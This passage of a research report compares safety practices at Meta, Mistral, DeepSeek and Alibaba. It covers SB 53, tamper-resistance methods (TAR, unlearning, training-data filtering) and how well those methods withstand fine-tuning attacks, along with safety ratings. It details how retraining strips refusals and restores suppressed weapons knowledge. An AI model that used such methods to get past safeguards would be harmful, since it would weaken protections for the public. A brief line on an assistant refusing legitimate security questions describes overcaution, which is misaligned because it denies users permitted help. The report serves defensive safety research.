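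| Requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees | Describes a channel that Meta was developing |

The law very probably shaped Meta's document, because the similarities are so specific. Meta could have added loss of control for many reasons, but it is hard to see why else it would also have adopted the law's computing threshold and its comparison with a world without AI.

Meta may not have worked directly from the law. In November 2025 the evaluation organisation METR published a sample framework that combined the requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code, both of which cover loss of control. METR (2025) marked the source of each clause and added its own examples and best practices. Meta could have used such a template, or copied competitors that were rewriting their frameworks for the same reason.

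Some of the most useful parts of Meta's framework go beyond SB 53, which doesn't require numerical pass marks or tests on retrained copies of a model before an open release. The law may even have encouraged Meta to word these parts loosely, because a company that breaks its own published framework can now be fined. That may be one reason Meta calls its pass marks for biology an illustration and promises only to "consider" attackers who retrain a model.

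Meta might need to change its reporting channel to comply with SB 53. Under the law, a company's officers and directors regularly receive employees' reports, but an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it. Meta planned to send every report to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. If either counts as an officer under the law, Meta would have to withhold from that person any report accusing them of wrongdoing.

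Meta's release of Muse Spark Open is also consistent with SB 53, which requires only summaries at release. Meta included detailed results in the model card and promised a full report later. The law doesn't regulate which weights a company may publish, so it can't explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April and opened a later version in October.

SB 53 probably had little effect on Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It would cover them only if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of that.

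### Promise, document and delivery

The table compares what each developer promised with what it had published by early December 2026.

| Developer | Promise | Document | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Signed the Seoul commitments; refused the EU Code | Frameworks in February 2025 and April 2026, with a renamed version in use by October | Detailed risk reports on Muse Spark; results in Muse Spark Open's model card, with the full report promised for after its release |
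| Mistral | Signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code | No public framework found | Outside testing of Large 4's preview and a refusal rate for hacking requests; no public assessment of severe risks |
| DeepSeek | Signed the Chinese pledge; did not sign Seoul or the EU Code | Policy summary in December 2026 | Safety results for R1 eight months after its release; no model released under the new policy yet |
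| Alibaba | Signed the Chinese pledge; did not sign Seoul or the EU Code | No public framework found | Qwen3Guard and its technical report; brief claims about Qwen4-Max's safety training; no safety results in Qwen3.8's model card |

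## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Pledges and laws can require a developer to keep a model's risks within limits. Once the weights are public, the developer's ability to do so depends partly on whether any safeguard can survive further training by someone who wants to remove it.

Ordinary refusal training does not survive fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, five of them with added defences. It scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and in a smaller trial a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93. Training on harmless data also raised the scores,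 so a company can weaken a model's refusals by accident.

Researchers outside the four companies have tried training models against simulated attacks, removing dangerous knowledge from finished models, and keeping that knowledge out of the training data.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It works like this:

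1. Suppress the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, using a method that retraining could easily undo.
2. Simulate an attacker who retrains the model for up to 64 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.
3. Measure how much the attack recovered, and adjust the original weights so that it would recover less.
4. In the same adjustment, keep the model's behaviour on ordinary subjects close to what it was.
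5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 hundreds of times.

The training minimises

λ₁ × (average recovery after simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (damage to ordinary abilities)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. For biology, the researchers gave the first term four times the weight of the second.

They tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge that Meta also uses. Guessing scores 25%. The table also includes RMU, an older method of removing knowledge.

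| Subject | Defence | WMDP before attacks | WMDP after attacks | General knowledge before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Biology | RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| Biology | TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | None | 47.8% | 47.8% | 68.2% |
| Chemistry | RMU | 27.5% | 46.0% | 67.6% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 28.4% | 27.1% | 56.5% |
| Hacking | None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 68.2% |
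| Hacking | RMU | 29.5% | 42.2% | 66.8% |
| Hacking | TAR | 23.6% | 28.6% | 60.7% |

TAR withstood fine-tuning far better than RMU, but it lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Few developers would accept that loss in a flagship model. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals did less well. After retraining, jailbreaks worked on it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

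TAR also depends on its designers anticipating the attack. One kind of attack broke an earlier version, raising biology accuracy to 58.7%. When the researchers added that attack to the simulations, the figure fell to 29.7%. Designers can therefore patch a known weakness, but only before release.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) later re-examined TAR and a second defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes to the original tests, such as shuffling the attacker's training examples, could make both fail. Tamirisa and colleagues then found a software fault that had limited their test attacks to data orderings already used in TAR's training. They had originally claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but with the fault corrected, the protection was consistent for 500 steps and varied at 1,000.

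Qi and colleagues compare such claims to ratings on safes. One rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know but doesn't mean nobody can open it.

Hossain and colleagues found that a published TAR model's worst score for harmful answers was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But it scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, although part of that drop came from answering in the wrong format. When they applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the other two. These tests measured refusals, where TAR had always been weaker, so they provide less evidence about its ability to suppress knowledge.

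### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget a subject. They are usually compared with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers that later layers use. RMU trains the model to produce meaningless numbers for text on the dangerous subject and to leave the numbers for other text unchanged. In the table, it lowers general-knowledge scores by at most 1.5 points, much less than TAR does.

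The table also shows how little RMU removes. The share of the suppressed knowledge that an attack recovers is

(accuracy after attack − accuracy before) / (undefended accuracy − accuracy before)

Fine-tuning recovers about 86% of the lost biology performance for RMU and 17% for TAR. If a few hundred steps restore most of what a model lost, the knowledge was probably still in the weights and RMU had only blocked access to it.

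This may be worse in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares RMU with several ways of filtering training data. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the most durable filter took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, and the gap grew with model size. The four developers' largest models have hundreds of times as many parameters.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

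In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether knowledge that a model never learned is harder for an attacker to add than suppressed knowledge is to restore. They built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data.
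2. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts and by AI, reads the remaining documents and removes those it scores as too risky.

A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search flagged. The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

The second stage used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. That share should shrink for larger models, because the filter does the same work per token whatever the size of the model it protects. If the filter needs *c* operations per token and the model has *N* active parameters, the share is about

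*c* / 6*N*

The same filter would add about 0.14% for a model with 42 billion active parameters, like Muse Spark Open. The larger drawbacks would be the time required from experts and the risk of repeating an expensive training run if the filter removed too much.

The filtered models scored near chance on a version of WMDP's biology questions that doesn't let a model compare the answer options, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one, and O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to retraining as the best methods applied after training. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning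 method.

In absolute terms, the barrier is lower than this suggests. Three hundred million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get, since even the fairly harmless WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. A group with its own biologists would have less trouble getting it.

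Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. An agent with web search could find such passages, though so could the person using it. Adding circuit breaking helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood both supplied passages and retraining together.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up toxicity from many sources, while precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents. If so, Meta's warning that a heavily filtered model may not recognise harmful material is a reason to keep insults in the training data,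 but not to keep papers on making viruses more contagious. Hacking skills are probably harder to filter out, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming.

### What later studies found about filtering

OpenAI tried a milder measure when it trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets, and found little benefit. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without this reduction. Halving the text is a much weaker measure than removing it, because a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain.

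In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the *Deep Ignorance* results in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They proved that the amount of information a model holds about a subject doesn't by itself determine how quickly it can learn that subject. They also rewrote the weights of a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model in an equivalent form, which left its answers unchanged but made it easier to retrain. In a short attack, the rewritten model learned the training questions about as well as the unfiltered model did.

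The experiment gives good reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a guarantee. But Rosati and colleagues go too far in suggesting that filtering may offer little or no protection. On questions outside the attacker's training set, the rewritten model scored 54%, up from 45% but still below the unfiltered model's 60%. The researchers ran each attack only three times, for fewer than 300 steps, so the remaining gap is also uncertain.

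A month later, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) proposed a stronger version of filtering in *DETER*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. In a model with about a billion parameters, undoing this combined method took 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. In their smallest model it took only three times as much, so the method may work better at larger sizes. General language ability barely changed, but the model lost some knowledge of biology.

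The attacker needed 2.1 million tokens, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone but still only about 0.01% of the original training data. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, roughly 1/3,000 of what the *Deep Ignorance* models had withstood. The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of that gap. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, and a model might reach that point partly by learning the vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions. A developer that advertises a filter's durability would therefore need to say what the attacker was trying to recover.

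### What the four developers have done

Meta says it filtered Muse Spark's training data. Such statements are hard to assess without details. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers, including Meta, had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

Muse Spark answered about 88% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and the downloadable Muse Glimmer answered 86.5%. A filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* should have produced much lower scores. Meta may have removed only material more dangerous than what WMDP covers, which would still be worthwhile, but both models have knowledge of the subject that the *Deep Ignorance* models lacked.

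Muse Spark Open also received what Meta calls "additional safety post-training". This can make a model refuse more requests and resist more jailbreaks, but it doesn't by itself make the model tamper-resistant. It comes after the model has acquired its knowledge, and unless the method is designed to withstand retraining, an attacker can reverse it with more training of the same general kind. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests may lose its refusals as quickly as one that refuses 80%. Meta may have used a method like TAR, since "post-training" is a broad term, but it doesn't say so in its announcement.

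Alibaba filtered attack-related data out of Qwen4-Max's training data, but kept that model's weights closed. The evidence on its open models resembles the evidence on Meta's. Qwen3.6-27B scored 84.8% on WMDP's biology questions in Meta's comparison, so any filtering left most of that knowledge in place. In *TamperBench*, the Qwen3 models that Alibaba had trained as assistants resisted tampering slightly better on average than the base versions, but none withstood it.

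DeepSeek warned R1's users about the risks of fine-tuning, but its V4 report does not mention filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data. DeepSeek also publishes base models, which have no refusals for fine-tuning to remove, so the only safeguard they could have is the choice of training data.

Mistral's refusal rate for Large 4 doesn't cover retrained copies. The company's older 7-billion-parameter chat model had weak safeguards to begin with, scoring 0.64 for harmful answers in *TamperBench* before any tampering.

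Any of the four may have done more without publishing it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) similarly concluded that public disclosures did not suggest that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

### OpenAI's retraining test

OpenAI ran such a check on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first retrained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero while preserving its abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

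The retrained model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, it generally did slightly better than the open models OpenAI compared it with, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and a Qwen3 model. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk and published the weights.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because OpenAI did not retrain the other companies' models, and doing so might have narrowed or closed the gap. It also judges a release by what is already available, which is a common weakness. But OpenAI did test gpt-oss in roughly the form a determined attacker would use.

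### Whether developers should have adopted these defences

Developers have strong reason to wait before adopting TAR, which reduces a model's abilities too much, or unlearning, which retraining mostly reverses. Relying on either could also give deployers false confidence. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that even a model that resisted all retraining would not be safe from every attack, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals without changing the weights.

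Filtering is harder to dismiss as immature. *Deep Ignorance* published its code and models, and the method took little compute. The protection doesn't have to be permanent to be useful, since some attackers will give up if they have to find expert data and spend weeks on a task that would otherwise take an afternoon. However, *Deep Ignorance* tested small models on one subject, and nobody has shown publicly that the results hold for models a hundred times larger. A filter would also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers want, and they are among the people who benefit most from running a model privately.

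*Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, after R1 and Llama 4, so its results could not have influenced those models. Muse Spark and DeepSeek's V4 followed about eight months later, and their developers may have prepared much of the training data before the study came out. That excuse is weaker for Qwen3.8 and Mistral's Large 4, which were released 12 and 14 months after the study. By then, a developer could reasonably have been expected to try a narrow biology filter or explain why it decided against one.

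The immaturity of the defences makes a test like OpenAI's more important, because a developer with no safeguard that survives retraining needs to know what its model can do without one. The full test was expensive, but a company that can train a trillion-parameter model can afford a smaller version, and existing methods can remove a model's refusals before testing.

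## Which outside techniques were taken up, and what predicted it

All four developers use safety techniques that outsiders invented, but none has published a retraining test like OpenAI's. The table shows the highest level of adoption each developer had reached by early December 2026. "None found" means only that the developer has published no evidence of the practice.

| Practice | Origin | Meta | Mistral | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
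|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Outside | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Guard models and filters | Outside, then Meta | Confirmed | Applied | Confirmed, on its own service | Confirmed |
| Outside safety benchmarks | Outside | Confirmed | Applied | Applied to R1 | Applied to Qwen3-4B |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Outside | Confirmed | Applied, hacking only | Announced | None found |
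| Third-party testing before release | Outside | Confirmed | Applied | None found | None found |
| Written safety framework | Outside | Applied | Announced | Announced | None found |
| Tamper resistance | Outside | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Some entries are generous. Mistral gets credit for dangerous-capability evaluations because it published hacking scores as a selling point, and for a framework because of the promise it made in Seoul in 2024.

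### What the independent ratings add

Two outside ratings cover all four developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then gave letter grades, each choosing how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is narrower. Its researchers check whether a company discloses 100 kinds of information, such as a model's size and how the company acquired its training data.

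| Developer | Safety index, overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Transparency index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | 31 |
| Alibaba | D- | F | D- | 26 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | 32 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | 18 |

The institute's grades for risk assessment and frameworks fit the adoption table, but this is weak confirmation because the institute relied mostly on the same public documents. The overall grades are less useful here because they also reflect military contracts, privacy, the treatment of whistleblowers, whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Of these four developers, only Meta answered the survey.

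The institute also contradicts itself about Meta. In its summary, it credits the company with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but in its evidence sheet it describes a programme restricted to privacy and security flaws. The grades are already out of date because they cover Muse Spark, DeepSeek's V4, Qwen3.5-Max and Mistral Large 3, but not Shieldstral, Mistral Large 4's outside testing, Muse Spark Open or DeepSeek's risk policy.

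Stanford's scores are older still. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers Llama 4, Mistral Medium 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3. Meta submitted its own report, while Stanford's team compiled the other three. Meta fell from 60 points to 31 in a year, and Mistral from 55 to 18 (Stanford University, 2025). The researchers had made several indicators harder, which explains part of these drops, but the average company lost only about 17 points.

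Among the four, DeepSeek ranks first on Stanford's index and third on the institute's. The R1 paper explains a good deal about how DeepSeek built the model, which earns points for transparency, but it contains no tests for severe risks. Open weights don't guarantee disclosure. The five open-weight developers on Stanford's index scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were all in the bottom half.

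The institute's evidence sheets are more informative than its grades because they include results from tests that other groups ran. On HELM Safety, a Stanford collection of five tests on which 1 is a perfect score, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored 0.98, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 0.80 and Mistral Large 3 scored 0.67. Mistral's score is probably too low. One of the five tests, BBQ, measures social bias with three-option multiple-choice questions. Mistral's model scored 0.14 on it, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero. Both scores are worse than guessing would give, so the models may have lost marks for the format of their answers. Without BBQ, Mistral's average rises to about 0.8.

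A high average score can also hide a serious gap. The Center for AI Safety measures how often models refuse hazardous expert-level questions about virology. It calls its figures refusal rates but treats lower ones as better, so they are evidently the share of questions a model did not refuse. On that reading, V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 refused none, and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview refused 0.5% despite its excellent HELM score. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 57.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also refused only 0.5%, so the problem is not unique to the four developers in this report. All four use refusal training, but at least three seem to have applied it mainly to more familiar kinds of harm.

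Openness does not explain all the differences between models. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models did worst on a new tracker of how AI agents behave. In the institute's data on attacks against agents, where lower is safer, V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 both scored about 91. But xAI's closed Grok 4.3 scored 90, and Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 76.

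### Did only the cheap filters cross over?

Until the end of 2025, the common summary of this record was fairly accurate: inexpensive filters had spread to open-weight developers, but dangerous-capability evaluations and tamper resistance had not. By then Meta and Alibaba had released guard models, Mistral was selling a moderation service and DeepSeek was filtering its own chatbot. Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek had not published a dangerous-capability evaluation of any flagship model, and Meta had said almost nothing about its tests of Llama 4. None of the four had shown that a safeguard survived fine-tuning.

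Even then the summary needed qualifying. Meta had run an uplift study on Llama 3.1 in 2024. DeepSeek had released no guard model, and Mistral did not offer its own for download until August 2026. Filters were also only partly an outside technique. OpenAI and others had moderation tools first, but Meta developed Llama Guard itself, and Alibaba and Mistral later compared their own guard models with it.

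Meta's reports on Muse Spark were an exception to the pattern for evaluations. Meta did better than OpenAI on the timing of outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, outsiders finished testing Muse Spark before Meta deployed it widely inside the company, but they finished testing GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had deployed it widely internally. Meta also gave outside testers a version of Muse Spark without refusal training.

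Meta has not adopted every kind of evaluation, though. The institute found no test of harmful manipulation and no uplift trial with human volunteers for Muse Spark. Meta had run such a trial two years earlier and seems to have dropped the method. Human trials are slow and expensive, and none of the nine companies had run one on the flagship model under review. None had commissioned outsiders to audit its safety evaluations either.

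All four developers have adopted some kind of filter, and one published detailed evaluations of severe risks in 2026. None has adopted tamper resistance.

### Cost, side effects and ready-made tests

Cost alone is a poor predictor of which safety practices the four companies adopted. It may have helped guard models spread, since they are usually small and fairly cheap to train. But the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* was also cheap, and none of the four has shown that it filtered an open model's training data in a comparable way. A safety framework costs even less, yet Mistral has not published the one it promised in 2024, while Meta paid for months of specialist testing.

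Developers may instead avoid techniques that make their models worse. This would explain why nobody adopted TAR, which reduced the model's general knowledge too much. It does not explain why they neglected evaluations, which leave the model unchanged. Meta has also accepted some loss of usefulness, since its assistant refuses more legitimate security questions than Muse Spark does by itself.

Ready-made tests spare a company the work of recruiting experts and writing its own questions. They also let it compare itself with rivals, so a company whose competitors publish a score has a reason to run the same test. Meta took the Cybench score for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's report, which was possible only because both companies had used the same hacking puzzles.

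Availability isn't enough to get a test adopted, however. WMDP has been public since 2024, and Meta ran it on a smaller Qwen model for its own comparison, but Alibaba left it out of the model card for Qwen3.8. Alibaba could have run it in about an afternoon, so the lack of a suitable test is unlikely to explain the omission.

### Customers, laws and bad publicity

Customers want some safety tools more than others. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website needs to stop it from insulting people, so it has much more use for a guard model than for a study of whether the chatbot could help someone culture a virus. This difference in demand fits the spread of filters. Stanford CRFM found a similar pattern in transparency, where the four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models.

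Mistral sells to regulated industries and armed forces, which might be expected to ask hard questions about safety, yet it scored lowest of the four on both indexes. Customers can also discourage safety restrictions. Mistral promotes Large 4 partly on the grounds that it will do security work that closed models refuse.

The influence of legal duties is easier to see. Meta's April 2026 framework follows California's SB 53 so closely that the law very probably shaped it, and Chinese rules require public chatbots to refuse certain questions. But Meta ran its Llama 3.1 uplift study before SB 53 existed, and DeepSeek announced its policy on severe risks although, according to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly covered such risks in mid-2026. The policy's vocabulary suggests that European law may have influenced DeepSeek.

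Bad publicity has not reliably predicted safety improvements. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Meta and DeepSeek had earned some of the worst possible grades on the institute's previous index. Both had a D overall. Four months later, Meta began publishing its reports on Muse Spark, and its next grade was a D+. DeepSeek released V4 the same month with no safety section in its technical report, and its grade fell to an F. Meta had started rebuilding its AI division well before the earlier grades appeared, so those grades can't have prompted its most important changes.

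Mistral responded to criticism of its first chat model by adding a one-sentence note. Enkrypt AI's findings were much more serious, but Mistral still disclosed little about the safety of Large 3, which it released seven months after them.

### Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Comparing Llama 4 with Muse Spark removes some of the differences between companies. Meta released both, a year apart, and published far more safety results for the second. Unfortunately, several possible causes changed at the same time:

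| | Llama 4, April 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Meta's earlier AI organisation | Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang |
| Safety staff | Before the hires from Scale AI | Includes people from Scale AI's safety team |
| Weights | Open | Closed |
| Law | SB 53 not yet passed | SB 53 in force for three months |
| Capability | Lower, especially on practical laboratory problems | High enough that Meta could not rule out a high biological risk |

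Capability is a poor explanation for differences in safety testing between companies, although a company has more reason to test a model that might be dangerous. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) judged in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that Muse Spark trailed DeepSeek's V4-Pro on most benchmarks. The two models came out in the same month, but DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of V4-Pro, which was probably the more capable model. V4-Pro also had open weights, which made such an evaluation more important.

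Meta's publication of evaluations does not depend on keeping a model closed. It published test results in the model cards for two later releases with open weights, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. Meta tested Muse Glimmer even though it was less capable than Muse Spark and the framework did not require an assessment.

The new leadership and staff remain a plausible explanation, since they were in place for all three models, but there are others. SB 53 may have led Meta to assemble a set of tests for Muse Spark, and running the same tests on a second model takes much less work than designing them. Meta may also have wanted to reassure people about releasing open weights again. The old leadership was capable of serious testing too, as the work on Llama 3.1 showed.

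Kan and colleagues attribute the rebuilding of Meta's AI division to the "disastrous" release of Llama 4, by which they mean the model's performance. Meta did not change its leaders for the sake of safety, so if new staff brought better safety testing, it was partly a side effect of trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Hiring people who know the techniques

Copying a published test is easier than learning to run it well. Testers have to know how to get a model's best performance, spot a broken result and decide whether a score indicates danger. Companies can hire people who already have this experience.

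In 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models. Kan and colleagues describe the deal as a way to hire Scale AI's chief executive, Wang, and the best people from its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. Meta names Summer Yue, who previously led safety research at Scale AI, as the contact for its Muse Spark report.

The report's contents fit this explanation. Scale AI helped create at least three of the tests in it, including one with the University of Maryland. The new hires had probably used these tests before and knew the people who maintained them. Still, most of the outside tests came from elsewhere. The new hires may have helped Meta choose and run them, but Meta could use a test without hiring its authors.

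In June 2026 Meta also hired three co-founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, along with other members of the team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*. Virtue AI made tools for automated red teaming and for filtering what AI systems do while they run. An internal memo gave the growing abilities of Meta's agents as a reason for the hires. Li and Song report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo reports to the head of FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. Meta did not disclose the terms.

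These hires came too late to explain much about Muse Spark 1.1, which followed in July with far better resistance to prompt injection. They could have contributed to the Muse agent in September or to Muse Spark Open in October, though Meta has not credited them with either. Song and Li also helped develop TAR, so hiring them brought expertise in tamper resistance to Meta, but when Meta announced Muse Spark Open four months later, it mentioned only additional safety training. Four months is a short time to adapt an immature method to an 816-billion-parameter model, so the next open release will be a better test of whether the hires made a difference.

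Hiring outside researchers has drawbacks for everyone else. Song and Li helped create AIR-Bench, one of the public benchmarks that the institute used to compare the nine companies, and they now work for a company that such benchmarks assess. Outside research also loses people whenever a large developer recruits a whole team.

Companies can adopt techniques without this kind of recruitment. Alibaba built a strong guard model and DeepSeek wrote a risk policy, though neither company is publicly known to have hired an outside safety team. Both projects drew on published work. Filters are especially suited to this approach because a developer can download and study someone else's.

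### What four developers can show about causes

Four companies are too few to measure how much each of these factors matters. Suppose a researcher marks each factor as present or absent at each company, and only Meta has adopted a practice. A factor marked at random, by tossing a coin for each company, would match all four outcomes with a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. With eight independent factors, the probability that at least one matches perfectly is

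1 − (15/16)⁸ ≈ 0.40

So even a perfect match would be weak evidence. The real factors are also not independent. Meta is the only American company of the four, the only one SB 53 clearly covers, and the one that hired Scale AI's safety staff, so each of these factors distinguishes it from the other three equally well.

Neither low cost nor a capable model guarantees that a developer will adopt a safety practice. Filtering training data is inexpensive, but the practice did not spread. DeepSeek's V4 was a capable model, but DeepSeek did not publish safety tests for it. Both factors could still make adoption more likely.

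The detailed match between SB 53 and Meta's framework is better evidence of influence than the order in which they appeared. Similar evidence that hiring had an influence would be an account from Meta's staff of who introduced which test, but Meta has not published one.

Outsiders can't observe everything these companies do, so adoption here means published adoption, and a factor that seems to predict testing may only predict publication. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, while DeepSeek reportedly completed an internal evaluation of severe risks without announcing it. If DeepSeek and Meta ran similar tests, the law would explain why only Meta's became public, but not why Meta ran them.

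An Illinois law, SB 315, should provide a clearer test of whether legal duty predicts adoption. The Future of Life Institute reports that the law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 and to publish a redacted copy of the audit. None of the nine companies the institute graded had commissioned a comparable review by June 2026. If the covered companies start publishing audits in 2028 and the others don't, legal duty will be a much more convincing explanation than cost, capability or hiring, none of which is likely to change for all the covered companies in the same year.
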